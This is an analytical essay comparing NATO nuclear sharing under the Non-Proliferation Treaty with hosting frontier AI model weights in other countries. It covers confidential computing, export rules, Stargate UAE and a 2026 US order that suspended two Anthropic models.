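The claim that the treaty does not restrict anything it does not name is strong for delivery vehicles, since Articles I and II mention only weapons, explosive devices and control. It is weaker for joint planning, which might itself be a form of control. Hood gives two dictionary meanings of "control": to exercise "restraining or directing influence" over something, and to have power over it. An ally in the Nuclear Planning Group has some restraining influence, but it cannot direct the use of a weapon. Hood concludes that the text does not settle whether joint planning counts as control.

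The broad meaning of "control" seems to cover too much. If it included any restraining influence, a government that persuaded Washington to withdraw a missile would have exercised control over it, and the treaty would forbid the United States to follow such advice. Hood nevertheless thinks that the non-NATO states in Geneva probably assumed the ban on control also ruled out joint planning. They had strongly opposed such planning earlier but did not complain about it when they saw the final text.

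Leonard Meeker, the State Department's legal adviser, saw no reason for a non-proliferation treaty to limit a host's ability to prevent nuclear weapons from being fired. His comments, attached to Johnson's memorandum, concern earlier drafts, but his reasoning applies to the final wording too. On this view, a second key is lawful if it can only block a launch, like the British key for Thor, but a key that let the host fire without the United States would give it control in any sense of the word.

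### Whether stationing is a transfer

"Transfer" can mean moving something from one place to another, in which case flying a bomb from the United States to Kleine Brogel is a transfer. It can also mean handing over possession or control, in which case the bomb has not been transferred as long as Americans guard it. The treaty's purpose seems to favour the first, stricter meaning, since a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons should not make it easy to move them into other countries. The United States and its allies answer that weapons spread, in the sense relevant to the treaty, only when another state gains possession or control of them.

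Opponents of nuclear sharing also point out that Article I mentions "transfer" and "control" separately, which suggests that a transfer need not involve control. Hood finds this inconclusive, because the drafters may have wanted to ban both handing over a weapon along with control of it and handing over control alone. The word "recipient" slightly supports the American position, because a transfer needs someone to receive the weapon, and at a Belgian base the people who receive it are American.

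The negotiating record also suggests, on balance, that the treaty allows nuclear weapons to be stationed abroad. In July 1966 Mexico's delegate observed that neither the American nor the Soviet draft seemed to forbid this, as long as the owner kept control of the weapons. India complained in September 1967 that the joint text did nothing about stationing weapons abroad or training foreign troops to use them, and Mauritius made a similar complaint about stationing in 1968. Czechoslovakia, however, praised the text for leaving "no loop-holes".

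Hood takes this disagreement as proof that the negotiators had no common understanding, so the record cannot settle the question. That applies the rule fairly, but India's statement is stronger evidence than Czechoslovakia's. India had read the text closely enough to name stationing and training as gaps, while Czechoslovakia offered general praise for a draft that its Soviet ally had co-written. Hood concluded that the record was inconclusive despite having expected to find that Articles I and II prohibited nuclear sharing.

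Handling live weapons is harder for NATO to justify than stationing them. Fisher thought it would be difficult to argue that allied troops who attached American weapons to their own aircraft had no physical access to them, even with coded locks and American custody. A treaty that banned only transfer allowed the practice to continue if the American lawyers' interpretation of "transfer" was correct.

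### The wartime argument

The weakest part of the American case is the claim that the treaty would stop applying upon a decision to go to war. No clause provides for this. Article X lets a state withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must give three months' notice and explain its reasons. A state would hardly need that procedure if war released it automatically. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, stated in 2011 that armed conflict does not by itself end or suspend a treaty. Its articles are not binding, but Hood treats them as further evidence that the wartime argument fails.

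Hood also relies on the 1985 conference of the treaty's parties, where they agreed that strict observance of Articles I and II was central to preventing further proliferation "under any circumstances". Hood reads that phrase as including war. This evidence is useful but not decisive, because a government that does not regard a wartime handover to an ally as proliferation could have agreed to the sentence without changing its position.

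The American lawyers had better arguments than the short answer of April 1967 suggests. Meeker reasoned that the treaty's purpose was to limit the number of governments that could start a nuclear war. If the United States had already decided to use its weapons, letting a Belgian pilot carry one would not increase that number. He also had a precedent in the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests and "any other nuclear explosion". The State Department had nevertheless told the Senate that the treaty did not prohibit the use of nuclear weapons in war.

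Fisher argued from American constitutional law that in a war, the president's power as commander in chief would override any restrictions in the Atomic Energy Act. That might settle a dispute between the president and Congress, but it doesn't change what the United States owes Sweden or Mexico under a treaty.

Alberque goes further and reports that the two sides agreed in September 1966 that the treaty would not govern control of nuclear weapons in a general war, when "all bets are off". Foster told the West Germans the same thing in January 1967, although he was trying to win their support at the time. Even if the Soviets did agree, they agreed only about general war, while the April answer refers to any "decision to go to war", which could include a limited conflict in which no nuclear weapons had yet been used. Meeker's version differed from both because it required full-scale hostilities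 that had begun or were clearly imminent.

Hood's conclusion seems right on the treaty's text and the ordinary rules of interpretation. Nobody is likely to take the United States to court during a nuclear war. The weakness of the wartime argument matters more in peacetime, because the host equips aircraft, trains crews and holds exercises for a handover that the argument has to justify.

### Who knew, and what Soviet silence meant

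Meeker had advised American diplomats to make the wartime exception "perfectly clear at Geneva" if the treaty left it unstated, because others might later accuse the United States of negotiating "under false pretenses". The United States did not fully follow this advice. The allies and the Soviet Union received the April 1967 answers, and so did some "key delegations", according to an earlier history that Hood cites. Hood and a research assistant searched the Geneva records and found no discussion of the American interpretation in the full committee.

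Under Secretary of State Nicholas Katzenbach wrote in April 1968 that public discussion of the American interpretation before the treaty reached the Senate would not be in American or allied interests. The administration published the interpretation in the Senate on 9 July 1968, eight days after the treaty opened for signature, when 56 states had already signed. A Swedish diplomat said in 1999 that Sweden had signed without knowing the American position, and that the wartime use of nuclear weapons by non-nuclear states went against its reasons for signing.

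The secrecy was only partial. Alberque notes that the press, scholars and delegates at the UN had discussed NATO's stockpiles for years, so an attentive government knew that American weapons were in Europe. The treaty did not bind a state until it ratified, so a government that ratified after July 1968 could have read the Senate record first. But a government could know about the stockpiles without knowing that Washington thought the treaty would lapse in wartime. A statement to one country's legislature also does not oblige other governments to object to it or accept it.

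The Soviet Union's case differs because it received the interpretation directly. Under the doctrine of acquiescence, a state may be bound by a position if it stays silent when the circumstances call for an objection. The Soviet delegation received the April document without comment and did not raise NATO in its later statements in the negotiations. According to Alberque, the Soviets also delayed ratification until they had seen what American officials told the Senate. They ratified in 1970, well after the interpretation had become public.

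American officials were less confident than this suggests. They prepared answers for allies in *Questions Most Likely to be Asked*, a briefing paper from March 1967. One question was how anyone could be sure that the Soviets would not adopt a contrary reading, and the suggested reply began "We can never be sure". Katzenbach wrote a year later that unilateral interpretations could not be expected to bind Moscow. He also recorded that the Americans had warned the Soviets of "a very serious problem" if they officially opposed the American reading, so the Soviet silence was partly a response to pressure.

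*Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, Selezneva's Russian account of the talks, is more guarded than Alberque's. She writes that the Soviet Union "allegedly" accepted nuclear sharing as compatible with the two articles, but still thought the practice violated at least the spirit of the treaty. It muted its criticism because it had a large nuclear force on its own allies' territory. Her account fits the American documents fairly well. The Soviet Union decided to tolerate NATO's arrangements without endorsing them.

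This evidence supports a decent case that Moscow acquiesced, at least in stationing and planning, but gives almost no reason to treat its silence as consent by the other signatories. The United States could reasonably argue that Moscow knew the terms when it ratified the treaty, but not that signatories such as Sweden did.

### Challenges at the review conferences

The treaty's parties meet about every five years to review how it is working. The first conference, in 1975, gave NATO its best evidence from the parties' later practice. The conference declared in its final document that all parties had "faithfully observed" Articles I and II, at a time when both superpowers openly kept nuclear weapons on their allies' territory. Yugoslavia did not block the document but stated for the record that the text did not reflect the deliberations.

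Objections continued at later conferences. Hood found that nuclear sharing never took up much of their time but that a handful of states kept raising it:

- In 1985 Sri Lanka argued that stationing weapons in a non-nuclear state was itself a prohibited transfer. Peru objected to plans to hand over control in a war.
- In 1995 the Philippines asked whether the Netherlands was really a non-nuclear state. At the same conference Germany defended NATO's position, saying that the United States had always kept command and control of the weapons on German territory.
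- In 2005 the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, called for an end to nuclear sharing under any security arrangement, and China called for all states to bring their weapons home.
- In 2022 the Non-Aligned Movement called nuclear sharing a "clear violation" of the treaty. China said that the practice was itself proliferation and that the parties had never universally recognised it.

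The parties' later practice can settle a treaty's meaning only if it is consistent and shows that they agree. Their practice under the Non-Proliferation Treaty meets neither condition. Opponents have objected to NATO's reading for too long and too often for NATO to claim that everyone came to accept it. The opponents cannot claim agreement either, because the NATO states have always rejected their view.

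After the Cold War, Russia brought its nuclear weapons home from eastern Europe and the other former Soviet republics, so it no longer had a practice of its own to protect. It then sharpened its criticism of NATO, and in 2014 began to accuse the alliance of breaking Articles I and II. Alberque calls this a break with a policy Moscow had held since the mid-1960s. Selezneva sees more continuity, because the Soviet Union had disliked nuclear sharing all along and the withdrawals removed its reason for restraint.

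Hood suggests that opponents would do better to rely on Article VI, which obliges all parties to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith. On this argument, NATO members did not have to end nuclear sharing when they joined the treaty, but they should have ended it by now if they had made continuous progress towards disarmament. NATO could reply that the American stockpile in Europe has fallen from more than 7,000 weapons to about 100. Hood accepts that states can disarm in other ways first, so the argument is stronger against creating new sharing arrangements than against keeping a much smaller old one.

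### Russia copies the example

In February 2022 Belarus approved a new constitution that removed its ban on nuclear weapons. On 25 March 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons there, and Russian personnel began training Belarusians the next month. Putin said in June that the first warheads had arrived, and President Alexander Lukashenko said in December that the deliveries were complete. Outside researchers have not been able to confirm that any warheads are there.

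Russia and Belarus offered little legal argument of their own. Putin pointed out that the United States had kept weapons on its allies' territory and trained their pilots for decades. He said Russia and Belarus would do the same "without violating our obligations". Seven months earlier, in August 2022, a Russian diplomat had told the review conference that NATO's arrangements were contrary to Articles I and II.

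In 2015 Russia objected to NATO training non-nuclear allies and involving them in planning. Russia has since trained Belarusian personnel as well, so it has little room to argue that its own arrangement is different because it merely stores weapons in Belarus. NATO governments can condemn the deployment as a threat, but they cannot easily call it unlawful without contradicting their own position while Russian troops keep custody of any weapons. China and the Non-Aligned Movement are more consistent, since they had already called for an end to nuclear sharing in general.

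### Why the justification held politically

Although its wartime argument was weak and many signatories had not consented to it, the justification lasted for decades, largely because the Soviet Union cared more about restraining West Germany than about ending nuclear sharing. In October 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his allies that he would not oppose NATO's arrangements if a treaty restricted West Germany. He had even considered tolerating the Multilateral Force, because it might bind West Germany to the United States and keep it from building a bomb. Poland's leader, Władysław Gomułka, described Khrushchev's position to his party with disapproval in a speech printed in NATO's *Negotiations of Articles I and II the NPT* (2018). Khrushchev's successors opposed the Multilateral Force more firmly, but they wanted the same limit on West Germany.

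A narrow meaning of "transfer" let the treaty give both superpowers what they most wanted. The treaty ruled out a jointly owned nuclear fleet but left American custody, allied aircraft and joint planning in place. A broader word such as "access" would have forced the United States to choose between the treaty and its nuclear arrangements with allies.

Private clarification gave the West Germans written answers they could rely on, and it let the Soviets leave those answers unchallenged without having to defend them to Poland or East Germany. Rusk wrote that it would be hard to pretend there was a treaty at all if the American and Soviet governments publicly contradicted each other on a crucial point. The United States therefore sought "Soviet silence, or non-contradiction", which was easier to get than a signature. But that silence left NATO with no Soviet promise to cite when Russia changed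 its position in 2014.

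## How a frontier model can be held in another country

A model is harder to guard than a nuclear bomb, which American airmen can store for years without opening. The model's weights must be decrypted inside the machine while the model answers questions, even when the host country controls the building. Developers try to protect them with confidential computing, in which the processor hides the weights from the people who run the machine.

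### From encrypted file to answer

A hosted deployment built this way would go through seven steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the site, along with the software that will run them.
2. The site's operator starts the software on approved hardware, inside a confidential virtual machine. This is a sealed-off computer within the computer, with memory that the rest of the machine cannot read.
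3. The hardware produces a signed report of what it is and what software it has loaded.
4. A key-release service checks the report and, if it is satisfactory, sends the decryption key into the virtual machine.
5. The software decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests.
6. Answers go back to the users, and usage records go to whoever the contract names.
7. When the developer has a new version, it sends another encrypted file and the operator goes through the steps again.

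The first five steps follow the *Architecture Summary*, a guide from NVIDIA, which makes the most widely used AI chips. In this design, the operator can run the service but cannot read the model, the requests or the answers.

Encryption scrambles the weights with a key, which protects them in transit and in storage. A common key length is 256 bits, which allows about 10<sup>77</sup> possible keys, compared with a million codes for a six-digit permissive action link. Guessing the key is hopeless, so an attacker would look for the key or for a place where the weights are already decrypted.

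Remote attestation (the report in the third step) determines whether a machine gets the key. The hardware computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret built into the chip. If an engineer at the site altered the software to save the decrypted weights to a disk, the fingerprint would change and the key-release service would not send the key. The developer doesn't have to trust the engineer, but it does have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever checks the report. Cohere, a Canadian developer, uses a checking service run by Intel, according to its *Confidential Computing Primer*.

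Protected execution covers the weights once the machine has decrypted them. Modern server processors can encrypt a virtual machine's memory and isolate it from the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer among several virtual ones. But a model runs mostly on separate AI chips, and the weights pass through their memory too. NVIDIA's H100 was the first of these chips to offer such protection, known as confidential computing, according to *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) from Stanford's Hazy Research group. The main processor still needs protection because it handles the weights and the users' text before passing them to the AI chips.

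| Protection | What it protects | From whom | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | The file in transit and in storage | Couriers, thieves and the site's storage staff | The weights while the model is running |
| Remote attestation | The key | A machine with the wrong hardware or altered software | Flaws in the approved software, and who is using it |
| Protected execution | Weights, requests and answers in memory | The site's administrators and other software on the machine | Flaws in the chip, and anyone who cuts the power |

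The same protections can keep the developer from seeing the host's data. Cohere's *Security Model* lists four parties that could normally access a customer's requests: the company supplying the computers, the software that runs the model, the model's developer and the operator of the service. Cohere's encrypted service is designed to prevent all four from reading a request or an answer while the model is working. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) also treats the two problems together. Irregular, as Pattern Labs is now called, describes the approach as a way to secure model weights and users' privacy. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that, with this approach, a thief would have to break the protections on users' queries to steal the weights.

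That is a good basis for an agreement between two governments that do not fully trust each other, since each has something to hide from the other. But a developer that cannot read requests cannot see whether someone is using its model to plan a cyberattack. It could put an automatic monitor inside the protected memory and let only certain alerts leave the machine, but the host would want to know what those alerts contained. The two sides would have to settle this before the first request, because changing the monitor would also change the software's fingerprint.

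### Known limits of the protections

Support for confidential computing varies between AI chips. Google's own chips, called TPUs, did not support it when elsiejang1 described the market in the newsletter *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. Anthropic runs its models on Google, Amazon and NVIDIA chips, each with a different security design. elsiejang1 concludes that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that holds them. A developer could send its best models only to sites with suitable chips, but it would then have fewer sites to choose from.

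Security also depends on the software inside the protected area. Hazy Research notes that customers who want protection from a cloud company must be able to inspect the virtual machine's software or bring their own. With a hosted model, the developer and the host might each refuse to trust software that only the other had checked.

Attestation also doesn't normally prove where a machine is. A server that passed inspection in Germany could produce the same report after someone moved it to another country. Microsoft has gone further with its own Maia chip, which "knows exactly where it's running in the data center", according to a Microsoft manager quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella talks up sovereign cloud credentials*. But Microsoft has no plans to offer that chip to the customers furthest from its own data centers, who use its disconnected AI service on AMD and NVIDIA hardware.

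The most serious limit is physical possession. Confidential computing is best suited to stopping dishonest administrators and hostile software. A host government that seized the machines could keep them for years and give them to a well-equipped laboratory. Researchers have broken the security of protected processors before, and some of those attacks required physical access. Wiesner had the same worry about a foreign power seizing a bomb fitted with a permissive action link.

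Purely mathematical guarantees would rely less on the chip, but they are still too slow. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model, but it slows the model down by several orders of magnitude, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. At three orders of magnitude, an answer that takes one second would take almost 17 minutes. The proof also would not stop anyone from copying the model.

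### Who runs the site

How the protections work depends on who runs the site. In a single data centre, different companies may own the building, guard it, own the chips, secure the software and use the computing power, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), a summary of an American export rule. Three arrangements cover most of the possibilities.

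| | American provider runs the site | Local operator, under the provider's control | Disconnected, on the host's premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the building | Provider or a local partner | Local operator or customer | Host |
| Employs the staff | Provider | Local operator, while the provider manages the system remotely | Host |
| Holds the keys to the weights | Developer | Developer, which releases them after attestation | The site must be able to unlock the model without outside help |
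| Can see the data | Provider, unless protected memory prevents it | Customer, and the operator if the design allows it | Host |
| Supplies updates | Provider, whenever it likes | Provider, over the network | Provider prepares them and the host installs them |

Custody is simplest when the provider runs the site, because its employees look after the machines and it can replace the model or shut it down without asking anyone on site. If the provider's staff leave, though, the host may have nobody who knows how to run the system.

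A local operator gives the host country more, because its citizens get the jobs and practical experience, and a company under its law controls physical access to the machines. The developer relies on attestation instead of its own guards. As long as the machines have to contact the developer for a key or an update, the developer can still refuse to provide it.

A disconnected installation, which suppliers call "air-gapped", has no link to outside networks. It suits a defence ministry that wants no signals leaving the building, but it makes custody of the key much harder. A machine that needs a key from the developer every time it starts is not fully disconnected. For it to start by itself, everything needed to unlock the weights must already be on the host's premises, though it may be sealed inside a chip.

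The developer then loses its quickest way to withdraw the model. It can refuse to supply the next version, but the version on site may keep working. The host is much better protected against a sudden cut-off, as long as the software has no built-in licence expiry and the machines can restart after a power failure. A government buying such a system should ask for a demonstration that the model can restart after a full shutdown without the supplier in the room.

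### Stargate UAE

The largest planned deployment of this kind is a one-gigawatt cluster of AI computers in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates, inside a proposed five-gigawatt campus. It is part of the first partnership under OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help governments "build sovereign AI capability in coordination with the U.S. government", according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*.

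Stargate UAE's division of work puts it closest to a site run by the American provider. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build the infrastructure, and OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle would operate it. NVIDIA would supply the chips and Cisco the network security, according to Middle East AI News' *Tech leaders unite to build Stargate UAE AI hub*. The Emirati state would be very close to the company building the site, because Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

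"Sovereign" here mostly means local machines and a lot of computing power. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models. That would be broad access, but the UAE could not keep the models running if OpenAI and Oracle stopped operating them.

Most of the project has not been built yet. The first phase, of 200 megawatts, is a fifth of the cluster's planned capacity and 4 per cent of the campus's. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reported in September that this phase was due to come online before the end of the year. In October, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described it as almost finished.

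According to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026), OpenAI expanded its relationship with Abu Dhabi in November by signing agreements covering energy, investment and public services, and funds in the region were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. These deals don't show that any OpenAI weights are in Abu Dhabi yet, because an agreement to use AI in public services does not require the model to run in the country.

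### Gemini and Microsoft on the customer's premises

Google offers its Gemini models outside its own data centres through Google Distributed Cloud, in connected and air-gapped versions. With the connected version, Google manages dedicated hardware that sits in the customer's building, on the customer's local network. Confidential virtual machines and remote attestation protect the weights and the customer's requests, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*.

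Google also lets other companies operate the system. Cirrascale, an American cloud company, offers Gemini this way in both versions, according to StorageNewsletter's *Cirrascale Expands Model Offerings to Include Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud*. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, says that Cirrascale or the customer owns the hardware and that the deployment is "completely outside of Google". His quotation comes from an unsigned repost of a news article, *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, which is weaker evidence than Google's own documents. According to the repost, the model also vanishes when the server is unplugged. This would make sense if readable weights existed only in working memory, which loses its contents without power, but an encrypted copy could remain on the disk.

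It is less clear whether customers get Google's newest models. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the service included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, with automatic updates, when it became widely available in August 2025. Those models were no longer Google's best by late 2026. Driggers promised "the most advanced Gemini models" in the Cirrascale announcement, but he was selling the service, and Google's documentation for the connected version does not specify a model version.

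Microsoft's offer gives customers more independence from the supplier. *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models* (Phillips, 2026) announced in February that customers could run large AI models on their own hardware with no connection to Microsoft's cloud. The software that manages the system also runs on the premises, so administrators don't need Microsoft's data centres to operate it. Microsoft still supports installation, updates and the system's general health. Proximus Luxembourg, a telecommunications company, said it would bring the disconnected cloud to local customers, using Microsoft's technology and its own expertise.

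Microsoft made the large models available only to "qualified customers", and in its announcement it did not name the models or say who holds any keys. If the models' weights are public, customers could get them elsewhere and nobody needs to guard them. If they include OpenAI's best unpublished models, Microsoft has placed some of the most valuable weights in the world on machines that its customers own.

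| Service | Status in late 2026 | Are the newest models included? |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | First 200 megawatts nearly finished in October; the rest planned | Ellison promises the most advanced models, without naming any |
| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | On sale, connected or air-gapped | Gemini 2.5 in August 2025; later announcements name no version |
| Large models in Microsoft's disconnected cloud | Available to qualified customers | Microsoft names no models |

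These announcements show that suppliers are willing to put valuable models in other people's buildings. But a product can be on sale without a government relying on it, so the announcements are poor evidence that any allied government has a current frontier model running in a sealed room of its own.

### The American rule on weights, and its repeal

For almost two years, American export law contained a control on the weights themselves. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered unpublished models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. It exempted any that had used less computing power than the most powerful published model. The Commerce Department believed that the control did not apply to any existing model.

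Exporting such weights to any country would have required a licence. The department would normally have refused one unless the destination was the United States itself or one of 18 listed partners. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) names the partners, which included Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain. Türkiye was not on the list, although it is a NATO member and hosts American nuclear bombs. Poland, also a NATO member, and the UAE were not on it either.

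The rule also required a company with the broadest kind of authorisation to keep at least 75 per cent of its advanced chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries. Officials wanted to keep advanced AI away from adversaries who might use it for biological weapons, cyberattacks or mass surveillance. Industry groups replied that worldwide controls would split supply chains and discourage other countries from using American technology, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*.

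The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The law firm Baker McKenzie wrote at the time, in *BIS begins rescinding AI Diffusion Rule*, that the control on model weights had "effectively been removed". A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the announcement was itself a rule that should have been submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the original rule was still legally in force. For the next six months, companies faced a control on weights that was legally binding but not enforced.

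On 19 November 2026, a new rule repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. No American export rule now singles out the weights of advanced models, though the government has other powers over the companies that own them. The new rule does control chips.

### What applies to chips abroad

Before the November rule, an exporter needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to send them anywhere if the recipient was headquartered in China or another restricted country, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from that addition but must report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*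 (2026). Holland & Knight also describes a new licence requirement for the UAE with an exception, which could matter a great deal to Stargate UAE, for deals that involve only entities the United States has approved in advance.

The bigger change is that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or other restricted countries. The threshold equals about 750 NVIDIA H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At about 700 watts each, those chips would draw roughly half a megawatt, so the first phase of Stargate UAE could exceed the threshold with a tiny part of its capacity.

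The control still applies after the chips are delivered. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need a new American authorisation if the data centre starts to provide restricted customers with that much computing power. Suppliers must also collect information about how the data centre checks its customers. Holland & Knight says that if the data centre will not provide this information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use.

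The rule may be open to legal challenge. The Commerce Department used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, because the customer received no hardware, software or technology. It had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it doubted it already had that authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

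The Non-Proliferation Treaty covers nuclear warheads but not the aircraft that carry them. By contrast, American export law now has detailed rules for AI hardware but none specifically for model weights. There is a practical case for this, because customs officers can count chips but can't see a file crossing a border. But an ally that already has enough chips could receive a frontier model's weights without any licence written for that purpose, and restricting future chip exports would not recover the weights.

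### Theft and seizure

Every additional site increases the risk of theft. Suppose each site had a 1 per cent chance per year of having a readable copy of the weights stolen. With ten independent sites, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be almost 10 per cent. Even one theft would be serious, because the thief could copy the file indefinitely. The real risks are unknown, and some foreign sites may be better guarded than American ones, but a developer has to add the risk at each foreign site to the risks it already runs at home.

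Supporters of hosting can reply that confidential computing makes a foreign site a much less tempting target, because if the protections work, a thief who steals a disk gets only encrypted data. The protections are strong against an ordinary criminal and reasonably good against a disloyal employee. They are weaker against an intelligence service with help from inside the building and plenty of time.

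A seizure would be more visible than a theft. If a host government took over the site, the developer could refuse to issue new keys and stop sending updates, and a system that had to renew its permission every few hours would soon stop working. That renewal requirement would also worry an honest host, which could lose the service because of a political quarrel or a cut cable.

Even without the weights, the host would have the chips. It could use them to run published models or train its own, and a 200-megawatt site would give it far more computing power than most governments have. While a foreign army that stole a locked American bomb would get nuclear material it might find hard to use, a government that seized a data centre could run other software on much of it. To do so, it would need capable engineers and chips that could start without the supplier's approval.

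Inspections could give the leader some warning. Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East* says that a 2024 American scheme for data centres abroad required on-site inspections by American officials as well as reporting, and that host governments might also have to give security assurances. The November 2026 rule abolished the scheme's special status for data centres. American officials can still put conditions on individual licences, but a host that needs no licence would not face them.

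### Missiles and drones

The war that began with American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran in February 2026 showed that data centres abroad can become military targets. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed its supposed location on a map.

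Reuters confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had also attacked. A nearby base may bring better air defence, but it also puts the data centre next to an existing target. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* predicts that data centres will attract more attention from adversaries that want to harm their rivals.

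An attack would destroy expensive chips and interrupt the service, but the model would survive because the developer has other copies. The host would suffer most of the immediate harm. An Emirati ministry that depended on the local cluster would need spare capacity elsewhere, perhaps abroad, which would defeat part of the purpose of having the machines at home.

Emirati officials are revising the plan. According to Reuters' unnamed sources, the later phases will probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of a single campus. Officials are considering air defences, underground buildings and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 says work is going ahead as planned and that it reviews the details continuously.

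Spreading the machines across several sites makes it harder for one attack to stop the service, but if every site holds the weights, the developer has more buildings to protect against theft. Officials could reduce this tradeoff by keeping the most capable model at a few well-protected sites and running weaker models at the others, but an attack on the protected sites would then take away the service the host values most.

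### Why a leader might still build abroad

The leader also gains from sites abroad, because some hosts have plenty of electricity and money, two of the main limits on AI development. The first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi is a $30 billion project. As part of the deal, the UAE also agreed to invest in American data centres, so some of the added capacity would be in the United States, out of reach of Iranian drones.

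The political gain may be larger. In return for American chips and other technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China. G42, which had worked with Huawei, gave up Chinese technology as part of a $1.5 billion investment deal with Microsoft. This is the best evidence that hosting can bring a country closer to the leader, because the UAE gave up something it was already using, but it doesn't show that the change will last. A host with a choice of suppliers can use a possible return to China as leverage in its next negotiation. American restrictions have also encouraged Chinese companies to develop better chips of their own, according to analysts cited by Silicon.

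An American developer can also become dependent on the host country. At full size, the campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). If a developer came to rely on that much capacity, a government that controls the power supply, and perhaps owns shares in the developer, would have considerable influence over it. The 75 per cent requirement in the 2025 rule would have limited this dependence, but it was dropped with the rest of the rule.

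## Who can grant, limit or withdraw access to a model

American export law no longer has a specific rule for model weights, but the US government can still stop a developer from providing a model abroad. In June 2026 it did so with a letter to one company, and two of the most capable models became unavailable to every customer that evening. Allied governments have since asked for guaranteed access, with little success.

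### Four parties that can stop a model

| Party | Legal means | Technical means | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Contracts and terms of use | Close accounts, withhold keys, change the safeguards or the version | Ignore an order from its own government without risking penalties |
| American government | Licence requirements, with civil and criminal penalties | None directly; it needs a company to act | Switch off a machine that no company under its law can reach |
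| Data-centre operator | Contracts with the developer and customers | Stop passing on requests, shut down the machines | Read weights that are properly protected |
| Host | Its own law over people and property on its territory | Block the service, cut the power, seize the machines | Make the developer supply a key or a new version |

Any of the four can interrupt the service, but some can interrupt much more of it than others. A host can end a model's use on its own territory, while the American government can end it almost everywhere if the developer obeys and can reach the machines.

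The operator matters most when a customer gets a model through a cloud company. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promised that one of its suspended models would return to Anthropic's own services the next day, but customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds had to wait until Anthropic could re-enable access there. Operators can also be slow to stop serving a suspended model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to check whether a provider might keep sending their requests to a suspended model.

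### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence through Project Glasswing. American and British government testers had helped look for ways around Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that a person close to the company had told Reuters the American government also approved the release.

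Anthropic and the administration were already in a dispute. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist.

On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, according to an official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

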